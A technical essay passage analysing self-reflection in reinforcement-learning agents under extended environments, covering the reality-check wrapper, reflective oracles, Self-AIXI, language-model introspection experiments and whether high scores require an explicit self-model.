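Suppose π always opens with a. A history that opens with b is then impossible for π_RC, so it keeps playing a however that history continues. Alexander and colleagues call this freezing. The definition of π_RC only compares actions, but they liken the agent to someone who suspects a dream and asks, "How did I get here?" In their 2021 preprint, they described the agent as concluding that it must be a simulation and freezing to avoid giving information to whoever is running it.

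Alexander and colleagues prove that π_RC never freezes in reality unless π already does. On the first turn, it has no past actions to check. On every later turn, the recorded actions are its own, so it passes the check and acts as π would. An agent and its reality check are therefore traditionally equivalent, and their runs in an ordinary environment are identical. In an extended environment, π_RC still does what π would do after the same history, but their histories may diverge because the environment can evaluate the two agents on impossible histories and reward them differently.

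The theorem has two further parts. Comparing the recorded actions with π's choices instead of π_RC's produces the same agent, since the two policies agree until the first discrepancy. Applying the check twice has the same effect as applying it once.

In the software library, the check is a wrapper around an existing learner. Before training the learner on a transition, the wrapper compares the recorded action with the one the learner would choose. After a single mismatch, it ignores all further training and repeats its first action. This works only if the learner chooses the same action when checked as it did when acting. A learner that made a new random choice each time could fail the check on its own real actions and then repeat its first action permanently.

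Alexander and colleagues made different predictions in the preprints and the journal version. In January 2022, they conjectured that the check improves most "good classic agents" on average across all extended environments, suitably weighted. These are agents that perform well in ordinary environments and whose designers did not try to prepare them for extended ones. In the journal version, Alexander and colleagues limit the conjecture to environments that depend on what the agent would do in scenarios that might be impossible for it, where they expect the check to help agents that are intelligent but not self-reflective.

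### A Q-learner in Ignore Rewards

The argument for both conjectures is that freezing makes an environment easier to predict. Alexander and colleagues illustrate it with a Q-learner in Ignore Rewards, where the agent does well by matching a copy that has never received a reward. A Q-learner's choices depend on its rewards, so it will almost certainly eventually take an action the copy would not have taken. If the agent has the reality check, its copy then freezes. From that point the environment rewards the agent's first action and punishes all others, a pattern that a Q-learner can easily learn.

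The trace below compares a Q-learner with its reality check. The two actions are a and b, all table entries start at 0, and ties go to a. The learning rate is 0.1 and the discount is 0.9, as before. The agent and its copy use the same random numbers, so both explore on turn 1, choosing b, and neither explores again in the turns shown.

| Turn | Original: agent / copy | Reward | Checked: agent / copy | Reward |
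|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b / b | 1 | b / b | 1 |
| 2 | b / a | −1 | b / a | −1 |
| 3 | a / a | 1 | a / b | −1 |
| 4 | a / a | 1 | b / b | 1 |
| 5 | a / a | 1 | b / b | 1 |

On turn 2, the agent repeats b because b has just earned a reward, while the copy, whose entries are all still 0, chooses a. The checked agent's copy then finds an action in its history that it would not have taken, and chooses b from then on. The checked agent tries a on turn 3, loses a point and returns to b permanently.

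With the check, the environment is trivial, as the argument predicts. But it is just as easy without the check, because the original agent's copy keeps choosing a. The check only changes the rewarded action from a to b, and the checked agent finishes two points behind the original.

The check can help more when the copy would otherwise stay unpredictable. Suppose a copy of an A2C agent has never received a reward and keeps choosing a and b with equal probability. The opposite of Ignore Rewards rewards the agent for differing from its copy, so an agent that always plays b differs only half the time and averages a reward of 0. If the copy instead always plays a, the same agent averages 1.

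### The scores before and after

The preprints report scores on the test of 25 environments and their opposites, with and without the check. These are the figures from Alexander and colleagues, with the differences added.

| Agent | Original | With the check | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.540 | 0.572 | +0.033 |
| DQN | 0.517 | 0.607 | +0.090 |
| A2C | 0.615 | 0.637 | +0.022 |
| PPO | 0.070 | 0.333 | +0.264 |
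| Simple | 0.757 | 0.715 | −0.042 |

All four learners improved. A2C's gain is the least certain, at about three times its standard error with only five random seeds. PPO gained the most, but it started close to 0 and still finished well below the others. The averages don't show which environments produced the gains.

Simple, which avoids actions that have led to punishment, did worse with the check. Alexander and colleagues explain that an agent incapable of significant learning doesn't benefit from a more predictable environment. They add that Simple isn't a good classic agent, so its result doesn't contradict their conjecture. Their explanation fits the lack of a gain better than it fits the loss, which is more than ten times the standard error. Simple still outscored every learner that used the check.

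The agent that acts at random and the agent that always takes the same action scored 0 both times. The reality check doesn't change the behaviour of the agent that always takes the same action, because freezing would only make it repeat that action.

### Balancing a pole with two joysticks

For the journal version, Alexander and colleagues tested the check in the CartPole game with two equivalent joysticks. On each turn, the agent chooses a direction and a joystick, and an extended environment, either Ignore Rewards or Incentivize Learning Rate, decides which joystick is right.

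CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step, which becomes −1 if the agent uses the wrong joystick. In the version used here, an episode lasts at most 200 steps. (A later version raised the limit to 500, according to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*.) An agent that keeps the pole up for all 200 steps scores 200 if it always uses the right joystick and 0 if it does so half the time.

Alexander and colleagues report that the check significantly improved both DQN and PPO in both combinations over 10,000 episodes. They give only learning curves, with no table of final scores.

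The design makes freezing likely. The check compares whole actions, so a copy freezes as soon as it would have moved the cart in a different direction, even if it would have used the same joystick. After that, the correct joystick never changes, and the agent can avoid every penalty by always using it. Copies also freeze in the combination based on learning rates, although the history there is the agent's real one. The copy has a different learning rate, so a history that is possible for the agent can be impossible for the copy.

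CartPole gives a reward of 1 even for the step on which the pole falls, and the published program then starts a new episode without signalling to the agent that the old one has ended. The agent therefore loses no reward by dropping the pole. But the learning curves show reward per episode, which depends on how long the pole stays up. Unless the modified DQN and PPO received some signal that the published program omits, the curves partly measure a skill that earned the agents no extra reward.

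### Where the gain comes from

Alexander and colleagues call looking back to verify one's own actions "an inherently self-reflective process". The checked agent does consult its own policy to decide whether to carry on or freeze, and it arguably even has an explicit self-model. But in a real interaction the check always gives the same result, so what the agent learns about itself never changes how it acts, and any improvement must come from the frozen copies.

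To separate the two explanations, suppose an agent makes exactly the same comparisons but responds to an impossible history by playing pseudo-random actions instead of repeating one. In Ignore Rewards, its copy would soon act unpredictably, and with two actions the agent would average about 0 unless it could work out the sequence. The comparisons alone therefore don't help there. The original agent benefits because its frozen copy behaves so simply.

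An agent also doesn't need to predict itself to notice the mismatch in Ignore Rewards. On every turn, the environment gets an action from the copy and then trains the copy on the agent's real action. A program could store each action it chooses and freeze if the next transition records a different one. It would need to remember only one action and wouldn't need a model of what the agent would do elsewhere.

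The experiments show that changing an agent's hypothetical behaviour can raise its score, even when its real behaviour after any given history stays the same. They don't show that the agent benefits from knowing what its hypothetical behaviour is.

### Why the check cannot help in Tempting Button

In Tempting Button, the altered history is always possible for the agent because only its last observation changes. π_RC therefore does what π would do. If π would push the button, π_RC pushes it too and loses the same point. The two agents receive the same percepts throughout, and their scores are equal.

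The same holds for any environment that evaluates the agent only on possible histories. In Crying Baby, for example, the environment trains the copy playing the baby on the copy's own actions, so the copy never has a reason to freeze. In Self Recognition, the check doesn't help the agent judge statements about what it would do next given its real past.

Alexander and colleagues suggest that an agent in Tempting Button needs to ask, "What would I do if there was a button here?" The reality check only tests whether the actions recorded in earlier turns are the agent's own, so it doesn't involve that question.

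### Environments that punish freezing

Whether the check raises an agent's overall score depends on all the extended environments together. The difference it makes is

Υext(π_RC) − Υext(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · [V(π_RC, μ) − V(π, μ)].

Alexander and colleagues divide the environments into those where the checked agent does better, those where the original does better, and those where the two tie. They write that the original would probably have the higher Υext if ties dominated the weights. This must be a mistake, because a tie adds nothing to the difference between the two agents' scores. The original has the higher Υext if the environments where it does better outweigh those where the checked agent does better. The ties include every ordinary environment, as well as Tempting Button once suitable discounting makes it well-behaved.

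They concede that someone could design an environment to punish freezing, for example by running the agent on impossible histories and taking away reward if it seems to freeze. They consider such environments contrived, and know of no natural-seeming environment where the check would generally do harm. They find it plausible that, with a natural enough reference machine, the check would raise the Υext of intelligent agents that are not already self-reflective.

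Their own proof about impossible histories casts doubt on the idea that environments favouring the original agent are more contrived. In that proof, the agent that always plays a is the reality check of an agent that plays b on one impossible history and a otherwise. The environment rewards a on that history, so the checked agent earns 1 and the original earns 0. If the environment rewarded b instead, the original would earn 1 and the checked agent 0. The two environments differ only in which action they reward, so it is hard to see why one would be more natural than the other.

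A more practical case is learning from someone else's experience, as a Q-learner can when it trains on another player's moves. An environment could train a copy of the agent on a recording of an expert's game, then let the copy play and give the agent the rewards the copy earns. An unchecked copy might learn a good deal from the recording, but a checked copy would freeze at the first move it would not have made itself and learn nothing more. The same would happen if an engineer trained the checked agent itself on the recording. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only histories of actions that the agent actually took.

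### Telling a learner what it would have done

Alexander and Pedersen propose a different transformation, which uses an agent's hypothetical action to guide its real one. They designed it for pseudo-visibility, the game mechanic in which a guard receives a penalty, q, for acting differently than it would if it couldn't see the player.

People seem able to work out how they would act without something they know. In the experiments reported in *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, 1,001 adults saw the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and tried to play as if they hadn't. They took about as many guesses as genuine players. Alexander and Pedersen knew of no state-of-the-art learner designed to reflect in this way, so they built the reflection in:

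1. The program checks whether the observation contains a pseudo-visible player.
2. If it does, the program erases the player and finds the action the learner would take on the edited scene.
3. It attaches that action to the original observation as an annotation.
4. The learner chooses its real action from the annotated observation, and later trains on annotated observations too.

A scene without a pseudo-visible player gets the annotation −1, meaning "no action". This rule also prevents an endless loop. To find the hypothetical action, the program must also annotate the edited scene, but the player is no longer in it, so the process stops there.

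Suppose the guard would patrol an empty hall. When a pseudo-visible player enters, the learner receives the scene with the player in it and the annotation "patrol". It can then learn the rule that departing from the annotation brings a penalty of q. If q is 2 and the loss from a theft is 10, chasing the player is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of theft by more than 20 percentage points. Without the annotation, the learner would have to discover from penalties which action avoids the penalty in each scene.

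This is a clearer case of an explicit self-model than the reality check, since the prediction affects the agent's actual behaviour. But Alexander and Pedersen also prove that the environment could supply the annotations instead, and that an unmodified learner there would take the same actions and receive the same rewards as the self-reflecting version in the original environment. They think the annotated environment might be easier to build with current technology, but they prefer to modify the agent because they regard the lack of self-reflection as the agent's shortcoming, not the environment's.

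They offer only an informal argument that the annotations improve performance. A theorem would be hard to prove, partly because it would have to cover every learner, including any that already reflect in this way and so might gain nothing. They imagine an environment that attaches a pseudo-random action to each scene with a pseudo-visible player and penalizes the learner for not taking it. If the game without pseudo-visibility was an ordinary decision process with pseudo-random elements, this one is too. A learner that does well in such processes should therefore learn to follow the pseudo-random annotations. The real annotations should be no harder to follow, because at worst they would look random to the learner.

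The argument gives a good reason to expect the annotated learner to do well, but it doesn't establish that the same learner would do worse without annotations. Alexander and Pedersen report no experiments. In one of their examples, a street racer avoids the penalty another way. It always swerves all over the road, so it can cut off a pseudo-visible player without being penalized, because it would have swerved anyway. Like the frozen copies, the racer succeeds because its hypothetical action happens to be convenient, and it doesn't have to predict that action.

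The same method could supply the information missing from Tempting Button. In each room without a button, the program would attach the action that the learner would take if there were one.

| Annotated observation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Bare floor, "would push" | −1, whatever the agent does |
| Bare floor, "would not push" | 1, whatever the agent does |
| Button | 1 for pushing, −1 for not pushing |

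Every reward now follows from what the learner can see and do. A Q-learner would still learn to push, because pushing gives more reward at a real button and has no noticeable effect on the next room's annotation, which depends on the learner's whole table of values. The annotations help the guard because its task is usually to match its hypothetical action. In Tempting Button, the agent has to change its hypothetical action, and the annotation only shows what that action is.

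## Can an agent predict its own choices without regress or contradiction?

The wrapper that annotates Tempting Button runs an ordinary procedure, because the learner underneath makes no predictions about itself. Self-prediction is harder when the prediction is part of the procedure the agent has to predict.

Suppose an agent's rule is to simulate itself in its present situation before it acts. The simulated agent follows the same rule, so it starts a second simulation, which starts a third, and so on without end. The agent therefore never acts, however much computing power it has, so its program doesn't define a policy.

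Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in computer science, lets a program contain a complete description of itself. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the theorem to give two programs access to each other's source code. Even with complete knowledge of their own code, the programs fall into a regress if each runs the other to find out what it will do.

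### Asking about a simpler case

The regress stops if every question an agent asks is about a simpler case than the one it is in. In Tempting Button, an agent on bare floor can ask what it would do at a button. If it can choose at a button without asking about its own behaviour, the simulation ends after one step. If it also had to ask at a button what it would do on bare floor, each simulation would start another forever. The annotation method for guards stops for the same reason, since the edited scene leads to no further questions.

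An agent can also predict its own choices on earlier histories without regress, because every history has a first percept, where the recursion stops. The reality check, which compares recorded actions with the agent's own, calls itself only on shorter histories. But following its definition literally takes a lot of computation. To act on a history of n percepts, the agent must work out its own action on each of the n − 1 shorter histories, and each of those calculations starts the same checks again. On a real history, where every check succeeds, the underlying policy runs once for one percept, and the number of runs doubles with each additional percept, reaching about 537 million for 30 percepts. The equivalent version from Alexander and colleagues checks against the original policy instead and needs only 30 runs.

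What an agent should do now may depend on what it will do next turn, which depends on the turn after that. A planner can stop after a fixed number of turns, but with two actions and ten possible percepts each turn, looking just five turns ahead means considering 3.2 million possible continuations.

### A question with no right answer

Stopping the regress doesn't guarantee a consistent answer. For example, an agent can't correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no to this?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because it has not answered no. If it answers no, it has done what the question asked about, so the correct answer was yes. Self-knowledge doesn't help, because whichever answer the agent gives makes that answer false.

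This might happen in Self Recognition, where the agent judges statements about its own actions. Alexander and colleagues describe the program in one sentence, which doesn't specify whether a statement can be about the observation that contains it. That depends on how the program turns numbers into statements, and a simple invented scheme shows that it could easily happen.

Let action 0 mean "false" and action 1 mean "true". Let observation k contain a statement about which action the agent takes on seeing observation k/2, rounded down. When k is even, the statement is that the agent takes action 0, and when k is odd, that it takes action 1. The last column assumes that the agent takes action 0 on seeing observation 0.

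| Observation | Statement | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | If this observation were 0, you would take action 0 | none |
| 1 | If this observation were 0, you would take action 1 | false |
| 2 | If this observation were 1, you would take action 0 | true |
| 3 | If this observation were 1, you would take action 1 | false |
| 4 | If this observation were 2, you would take action 0 | false |

Every statement except the one for observation 0 is about a lower number, so an agent can answer it by simulating itself on that lower number. Even for observation 1,000,000, the chain reaches 0 in 20 steps. The statement for observation 0 is about observation 0 itself, and neither answer is right: answering "false" means taking action 0, which makes the statement true, while answering "true" means taking action 1, which makes it false. A designer could swap the meanings of the two actions, which would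 make either answer right, or leave observation 0 out.

The environment itself contains no contradiction. It evaluates the policy on observation 0, compares the results and takes away a point whatever the agent does. If one statement in 100 were of this kind, the best possible average would fall from 1 to 0.98, but self-prediction could still help with the other 99.

Answering observation 0 at random, with even odds, would make the agent right half the time if the environment's copy of the agent chose its answer independently. But the library requires identically trained copies to act identically, so the copy always gives the same answer as the agent, and the agent is always wrong.

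Fallenstein and colleagues find the same difficulty in the game Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match and the second wins if they differ. If both are deterministic programs and each can predict the other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent, because the loser would have foreseen the loss and switched. Giving both players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program ever stops, doesn't solve the problem. The oracle lets a player predict ordinary programs, but an opponent that also has the oracle isn't an ordinary program.

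### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues' solution is an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. A question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" The rules are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If it is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If it equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

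Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 0.5, and then does the opposite. If the probability were above 0.5, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below 0.5, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. The only consistent probability is 0.5, where the oracle may answer at random. It answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time.

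Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for all such questions at once, provided that each program is certain, or all but certain, to stop and output 0 or 1. A program can also narrow down its own probabilities by querying the oracle with different values of p. Ten questions are enough to place a probability within about a thousandth.

An agent can choose an action by asking a single question. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and the agent values these at 1 and 0.75. It describes to the oracle a coin that lands on 1 with probability

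(0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375,

and asks whether that probability is greater than 0.5. The oracle answers no, so the agent takes action 0. The formula gives more than 0.5 whenever action 1 has the higher expected value. The payoffs can depend on other agents that make their choices in the same way, and nobody gets stuck in a loop, because each agent asks the oracle instead of running the others.

Such agents always play a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In Matching Pennies, both choose heads half the time. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium has a reflective oracle that produces it. In Bell and colleagues' game, two players get 2 each if both choose a and 1 each if both choose b. One reflective oracle leads both to choose a, and another leads both to choose b. The agents predict one another equally well with either oracle, but earn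 half as much with the second.

An agent can ask the oracle about a program that runs the agent's own code on any history, as long as the code returns an answer for that history. This includes histories that contain actions the agent would never take.

But a reflective oracle can't simply be run as a program. For a limited set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find suitable answers by computing a Nash equilibrium of a specially built game. For the program that contradicts itself, the game needs only three players. For the general case, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* constructs *limit-computable* strategies, meaning that a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell when they have settled. Υext covers only computable agents, so an agent that depends on a full reflective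 oracle has no Υext score unless someone extends the definition.

Fallenstein and colleagues also assume that separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when the question is the same. Copies in the software library share their random draws, so the oracle's solution wouldn't apply there directly.

### Learning to predict oneself

An agent can avoid simulating itself by learning to predict its actions from its history, much as it learns to predict the environment. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in an agent called Self-AIXI. Self-AIXI predicts its future actions using a weighted set of hypotheses about its own policy, instead of searching exhaustively through them as AIXI does. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward, given those predictions.

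The self-model improves as the agent observes its own actions. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses, that it always pushes buttons and that it pushes each one with a probability of 50%. After five pushes in a row, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, and the agent predicts another push with a probability of 98.5%.

No regress arises, because the self-model is a statistical forecast that doesn't rerun the agent's decision procedure. Self-AIXI compares all the available actions and uses the forecast only for later turns, so it doesn't need to forecast its present action to choose it.

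Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the value of Self-AIXI's policy and the best value achievable under its beliefs shrinks to zero. One of the proof's two assumptions about the agent is that its true policy is among its hypotheses. This is a strong assumption, because the policy depends on the whole set of hypotheses, which must include the policy itself. Meulemans and colleagues call the assumption crucial and report that later work used reflective oracles to satisfy it. So although Self-AIXI's method of choosing avoids the regress, the guarantee that it chooses well may still depend on solving the problem of self-reference.

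The other assumption concerns departures from the agent's usual behaviour. If the agent takes the worst possible action for one turn, its expected shortfall from the best achievable value must be less than 1/γ times what it would have been after its own choice, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the shortfall can be at most about 11% greater. An agent fails this condition if, for example, it plays almost perfectly in the situations it usually reaches but would be helpless after one wrong action. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in exotic cases.

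*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) calls the assumptions in this proof unjustified, citing an earlier criticism by Wyeth. It proposes a version of Self-AIXI that takes a random action with a small fixed probability, and gives a proof without such assumptions that this version eventually comes close to optimal play.

Catt and colleagues also compared rough, computable approximations of the two agents. The self-predicting one outperformed the planning one in three environments and matched it in two others. These were ordinary environments, so the results suggest that self-prediction can partly replace search but don't show how it performs when rewards depend on hypothetical actions.

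### What the learned self-model misses

Self-AIXI's guarantees hold on average over the histories it produces. It can't learn from its record what it would do on impossible histories. Suppose its self-model gives a weight of 0.3 to "always play a" and 0.1 to "play a, except on one history where I have already played b". The two hypotheses make the same predictions on every history the agent can meet while it plays a, so after a million turns the odds between them are still 3 to 1.

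The self-model does even worse if an environment runs a copy of Self-AIXI on an impossible history. The copy treats the recorded actions as its own and updates its beliefs about itself. Because its true policy gave one of those actions zero probability, the copy permanently assigns zero weight to the correct hypothesis about itself. It then predicts its future behaviour using whichever other hypotheses fit the record. The version that sometimes acts at random avoids this because it gives every action some probability, so no history is strictly impossible. However, it still has little evidence about histories it would reach only through a long run of unlikely actions.

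An agent can have trouble predicting its own choice even in some histories that are possible. When a room in Tempting Button has no button, the question is what the agent would do if it had one. The agent has met buttons before, but not on this turn, and its record doesn't rule out a policy that treats real and imagined buttons differently. A preference for simple hypotheses would favour the prediction that it would do what it usually does.

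### Treating oneself as part of the world

Meulemans and colleagues point out that Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. It has a self-model, but its model of the environment doesn't include the agent. Their own agents predict actions and percepts together, so they can learn about each from the other.

An agent about to play a game with another player might give equal weight to the hypotheses that both players will cooperate and that neither will. If it then finds itself cooperating, it rules out the second hypothesis and expects the other player to cooperate as well. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and the other player would update only its self-model, and would still give the other player a 50% chance of cooperating.

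In an extended environment, joint beliefs could also let an agent learn about histories it never experiences. In Ignore Rewards, a reward of 1 means the agent's action matched the one its copy took after the same history with every reward set to 0, even if the agent could never have had that altered history. An agent whose hypotheses include this connection can use the reward as evidence about what it would have done after the altered history. None of Self-AIXI's hypotheses include the connection, because its hypotheses about the environment take only the actual history as input.

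This works only where the agent's percepts depend on the hypothetical actions. If nothing the agent observes depends on what it would do after some impossible history, joint beliefs give it no more evidence about that action than separate beliefs do. But then the action doesn't affect its reward either.

### Do language models predict themselves?

Some of the most direct experiments on self-prediction use language models, the programs behind chatbots. A fair test compares a model's forecasts of its own answers with the forecasts of a second model trained on the same examples of those answers. Checking the first model's accuracy alone isn't enough, because it might be right only because most models behave the same way, or because it has learned from the examples, as an outsider could.

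Binder, Chua, Korbak and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to answer questions about their own hypothetical responses, such as what the second character of their response to a given prompt would be. They then trained other models on the first models' behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted properties of its own responses with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted those properties with only 31.8% accuracy after training on Llama's behaviour. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions mostly changed to match.

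The advantage appeared on simple tasks, but the researchers could not produce it on more complex ones or on tasks unlike those in the training. The questions also avoid the regress, since each is about a response to an ordinary prompt that doesn't itself call for a self-prediction.

Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, comparing each model's answers to direct questions with the probabilities it assigned to strings of words. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Unlike Binder and colleagues, Song and colleagues did not first train the models to predict their own behaviour, which may explain part of the difference in results.

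In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo, Huang and colleagues also got a positive result by training models to describe their internal processing, including how particular parts of an input affect the output. The models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable.

None of these experiments measures reward in an extended environment, so they provide evidence on whether self-modelling is feasible but not on whether it raises an agent's score.

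## Can an agent do well without representing itself?

An agent may be able to predict its own choices without needing to. By definition, Υext sums only over environments that respond to a program's policy rather than its code, so a program with an explicit self-model and one without get the same Υext if they compute the same policy.

This is a problem for using the score to measure self-reflection. Alexander and colleagues define a self-reflective agent by what it bases its actions on, which depends on how it works internally. We could say that any two programs with the same policy are equally self-reflective, but then the claim that good performance requires self-reflection would mean little more than that it requires a good policy. If self-reflection is an internal process, a high score guarantees it only if every program that computes a high-scoring policy is self-reflective, and for runs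 of limited length there is always one that isn't.

### A table of every answer

That program is a lookup table that lists an action for every history up to some length. On each turn, it finds the current history and returns the matching action. One way to build the table is to run a self-modelling agent on each of these histories and record what the agent does.

With four possible percepts and two actions, there are 4¹⁰ × 2⁹, or about 537 million, histories that end at the tenth percept. The table also needs the shorter histories. In an ordinary environment, the table could leave out histories that can't occur, but an extended environment may simulate the agent's response to any of them.

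| Percepts in the longest history | Entries for an ordinary environment | Entries for an extended environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,364 | 18,724 |
| 10 | 1,398,100 | 613,566,756 |

The ten-percept table for extended environments takes up about 77 megabytes at one bit per entry, small enough for an ordinary phone. Each further turn makes the table about eight times larger, so 20 turns would need about 82,000 terabytes. Some environments also simulate the agent on histories longer than the run. False Memories, for example, puts invented turns before the real ones, so a ten-turn run with five invented turns needs entries for histories of 15 percepts.

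A finite table can't cover every history in an endless run, but it can do nearly as well as a complete one if later rewards are discounted. Suppose the possible reward shrinks by 10% each turn and adds up to at most 1. After 44 turns, less than 0.01 is left to gain or lose. If the table copies a self-modelling agent for those turns, and on any longer histories the environment looks up during them, it will score within 0.02 of that agent whatever it does afterwards. The table would need at least 3 × 10³⁹ entries, so it is a logical possibility and not a practical design.

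Whether the table models its own behaviour depends on what counts as modelling. In the weakest sense, an agent models its own behaviour if its hypothetical actions are the ones the environments reward, and the table does this as well as the agent it copies. The table has no explicit self-model, because no part of it predicts one action in order to choose another. A third sense, which is harder to judge, requires the agent's processing to carry information about what it would do elsewhere. The table fails this test in Tempting Button, because on bare floor the program reads the entry for bare floor and doesn't use the entry for a button. It passes in Self Recognition, because the entry for each statement correctly describes another entry.

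### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block used a similar machine in his 1981 paper "Psychologism and Behaviorism" to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. His machine stores every sensible conversation up to a fixed length. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could converse sensibly up to that length, but Block denied that it was intelligent, because the only intelligence it showed was that of the people who wrote the stored conversations.

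Block's argument relies on the judgement that his machine isn't intelligent, which a critic can reject. The argument about extended environments doesn't depend on this judgement, because someone who thinks the table is highly intelligent can still see that it has no component that predicts its own actions.

An extended environment has more access than Block's judge, who sees only the conversation that takes place. It can also compute what the machine would have said in other conversations, including ones whose transcripts attribute to the machine things it would never say. But a lookup table with more entries could produce those outputs too, so even this extra access doesn't reveal how a program arrives at its outputs.

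If somebody filled in the table by running the original agent, then self-modelling did take place earlier, as a defender of the necessity claim might point out. But the claim is about the agent that earns the score, and the same table could have come from a process that involved no self-modelling.

### What limited memory changes

A better reply is that nobody can build such tables for long runs. A compact agent facing environments it has never seen can't store an answer for every history, so it has to work its answers out, and it can consult the policy it already has.

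In Self Recognition, an agent could judge each statement by running its own decision procedure on the observation the statement mentions. This needs only a few extra lines of code and some extra running time, whereas storing the answers to a million statements takes a million bits.

But a compact program can also do well at Self Recognition without consulting itself. In the numbering described earlier, observation k contains the statement that the agent answers "false" (if k is even) or "true" (if k is odd) on observation k/2, rounded down. In binary, k/2 rounded down is k without its last digit. The right answer for k is the same as the agent's answer for that shorter number if the dropped digit is 1, and the opposite if it is 0. An agent that answers "false" on observations 0 and 1 can therefore get every later answer right by checking whether k has an even or odd number of zeros in binary,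 answering "false" if even and "true" if odd.

| Observation | In binary | Number of zeros | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | false |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | true |
| 3 | 11 | 0 | false |
| 4 | 100 | 2 | false |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | true |

An odd number of zeros means "true" and an even number means "false". One million has 13 zeros in binary, so its answer is "true". This program fits on a few lines and is right about every statement except the one for observation 0, which has no right answer. Its answers describe its own policy accurately, so they carry information about its hypothetical actions. Yet the program only counts digits. It has no explicit self-model, and nothing in it marks the calculation as being about itself.

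The rule works only for this numbering, and somebody had to discover it. If a designer scrambled the statements, the program would fail, but an agent that reads each statement and consults itself would still work (as long as the statements still lead back to simpler cases). Consulting itself therefore helps an agent cope with many environments that nobody has analysed beforehand. Such an agent may well do better on average over a vast range of environments, which makes the reply from limited resources plausible, though it is still a guess about which compact programs do best.

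### What a proof would need

The necessity claim already needs a reference machine and a threshold θ for good performance. To turn the guess into a theorem, someone would also have to fix limits on program length and on computing time per turn. The theorem would then say that, within those limits,

best Υext without a self-model < θ ≤ best Υext with one.

One example of a successful self-modelling agent is enough to establish the right-hand side, but the left-hand side covers every program that lacks a self-model, including fixed rules, ordinary learners, digit-counters and methods nobody has thought of. It is notoriously hard to prove that no short, fast program can do a given job.

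Counting programs doesn't show whether a small program can score well. In the example above, there are about 2^613,566,756 different policies for histories of up to ten percepts. A one-megabyte program contains only about eight million bits, so almost none of these policies fit into a megabyte. But the policies that score well may be among the few that fit, since a policy can be as short as "never push", which takes one line.

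The theorem would also need a test for whether a program contains a self-model, and the result would have to depend on the program, not only on its policy. A programmer can take an agent with a separate self-model and merge its instructions into the rest of the code until no distinct component is left. The merged program takes the same actions and need not be much longer or slower. If it counts as lacking a self-model, the theorem is false, because the two programs have the same score. The test would therefore have to identify a kind of calculation, however the code is laid out, without counting every successful program as a self-modeller. Alexander and colleagues' informal definition of self-reflection isn't precise enough for this.

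### Choosing a policy from outside

A good policy can also come from a search that keeps whichever policy earns the most. In Tempting Button, suppose the search runs two candidates, always pushing and never pushing, for 100 turns each and adds up each one's rewards. If the rooms come up at random, always pushing totals about −50 and never pushing about +50, each give or take 9, so the search keeps the policy of never pushing.

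The search needs to store only two candidates and two totals. The policy it selects is a fixed rule that does no searching or predicting. The actions it would take at a button suit the environment, but none of its processing on bare floor depends on them.

A value-based learner fails here because it compares actions under a fixed policy. The search compares complete runs, in which the environment has already responded to the policy being tested, so the total reward includes any penalties on bare floor.

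The same thing works if the search changes the policy in small steps. Let q be the probability that the policy pushes a button. Raising q from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the average reward from rooms with buttons and takes away 0.3 in rooms without them. A learner that measures only the effect of its actions detects the gain of 0.1 and raises q further. A search that measures the whole reward detects a fall from 0.1 to −0.1 and lowers q, without any information about why the reward fell.

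Bell and colleagues mention earlier studies of learners that assign values directly to policies, and these usually show that the learner converges to the policy with the highest expected utility among those it considers. Bell and colleagues also point to newer methods that learn to predict expected reward as a function of the policy. Such a method should in principle avoid the failures of value-based learners, though they say its practicality remains to be seen. An agent that uses it comes closer to representing itself, because a description of its policy is one of the inputs to its calculations, but it still predicts rewards and not its own actions.

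Policy search finds a policy for only one environment, and this weakness matters for the necessity claim. Neither "always push" nor "never push" does well in both Tempting Button and its reversed version. An agent that tries out both rules while it acts can cope with both environments, but the search is then part of the agent, so the environment's copies of the agent run it too. That does no harm in Tempting Button, but in Reverse History a copy would receive the trials in the opposite order, and if it kept its totals by turn number, it would credit rewards to the wrong rules.

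Alternatively, an outer search could score whole agents by their average performance over many environments and keep the best one. Like Υext, this search ignores what is inside the agents, so it will return one with an explicit self-model if such agents score highest. Selection from outside therefore shows that nobody has to put a self-model in deliberately, and that an agent doesn't need one to do well in a single environment like Tempting Button. It doesn't show whether the agent that scores best across many environments would have one.

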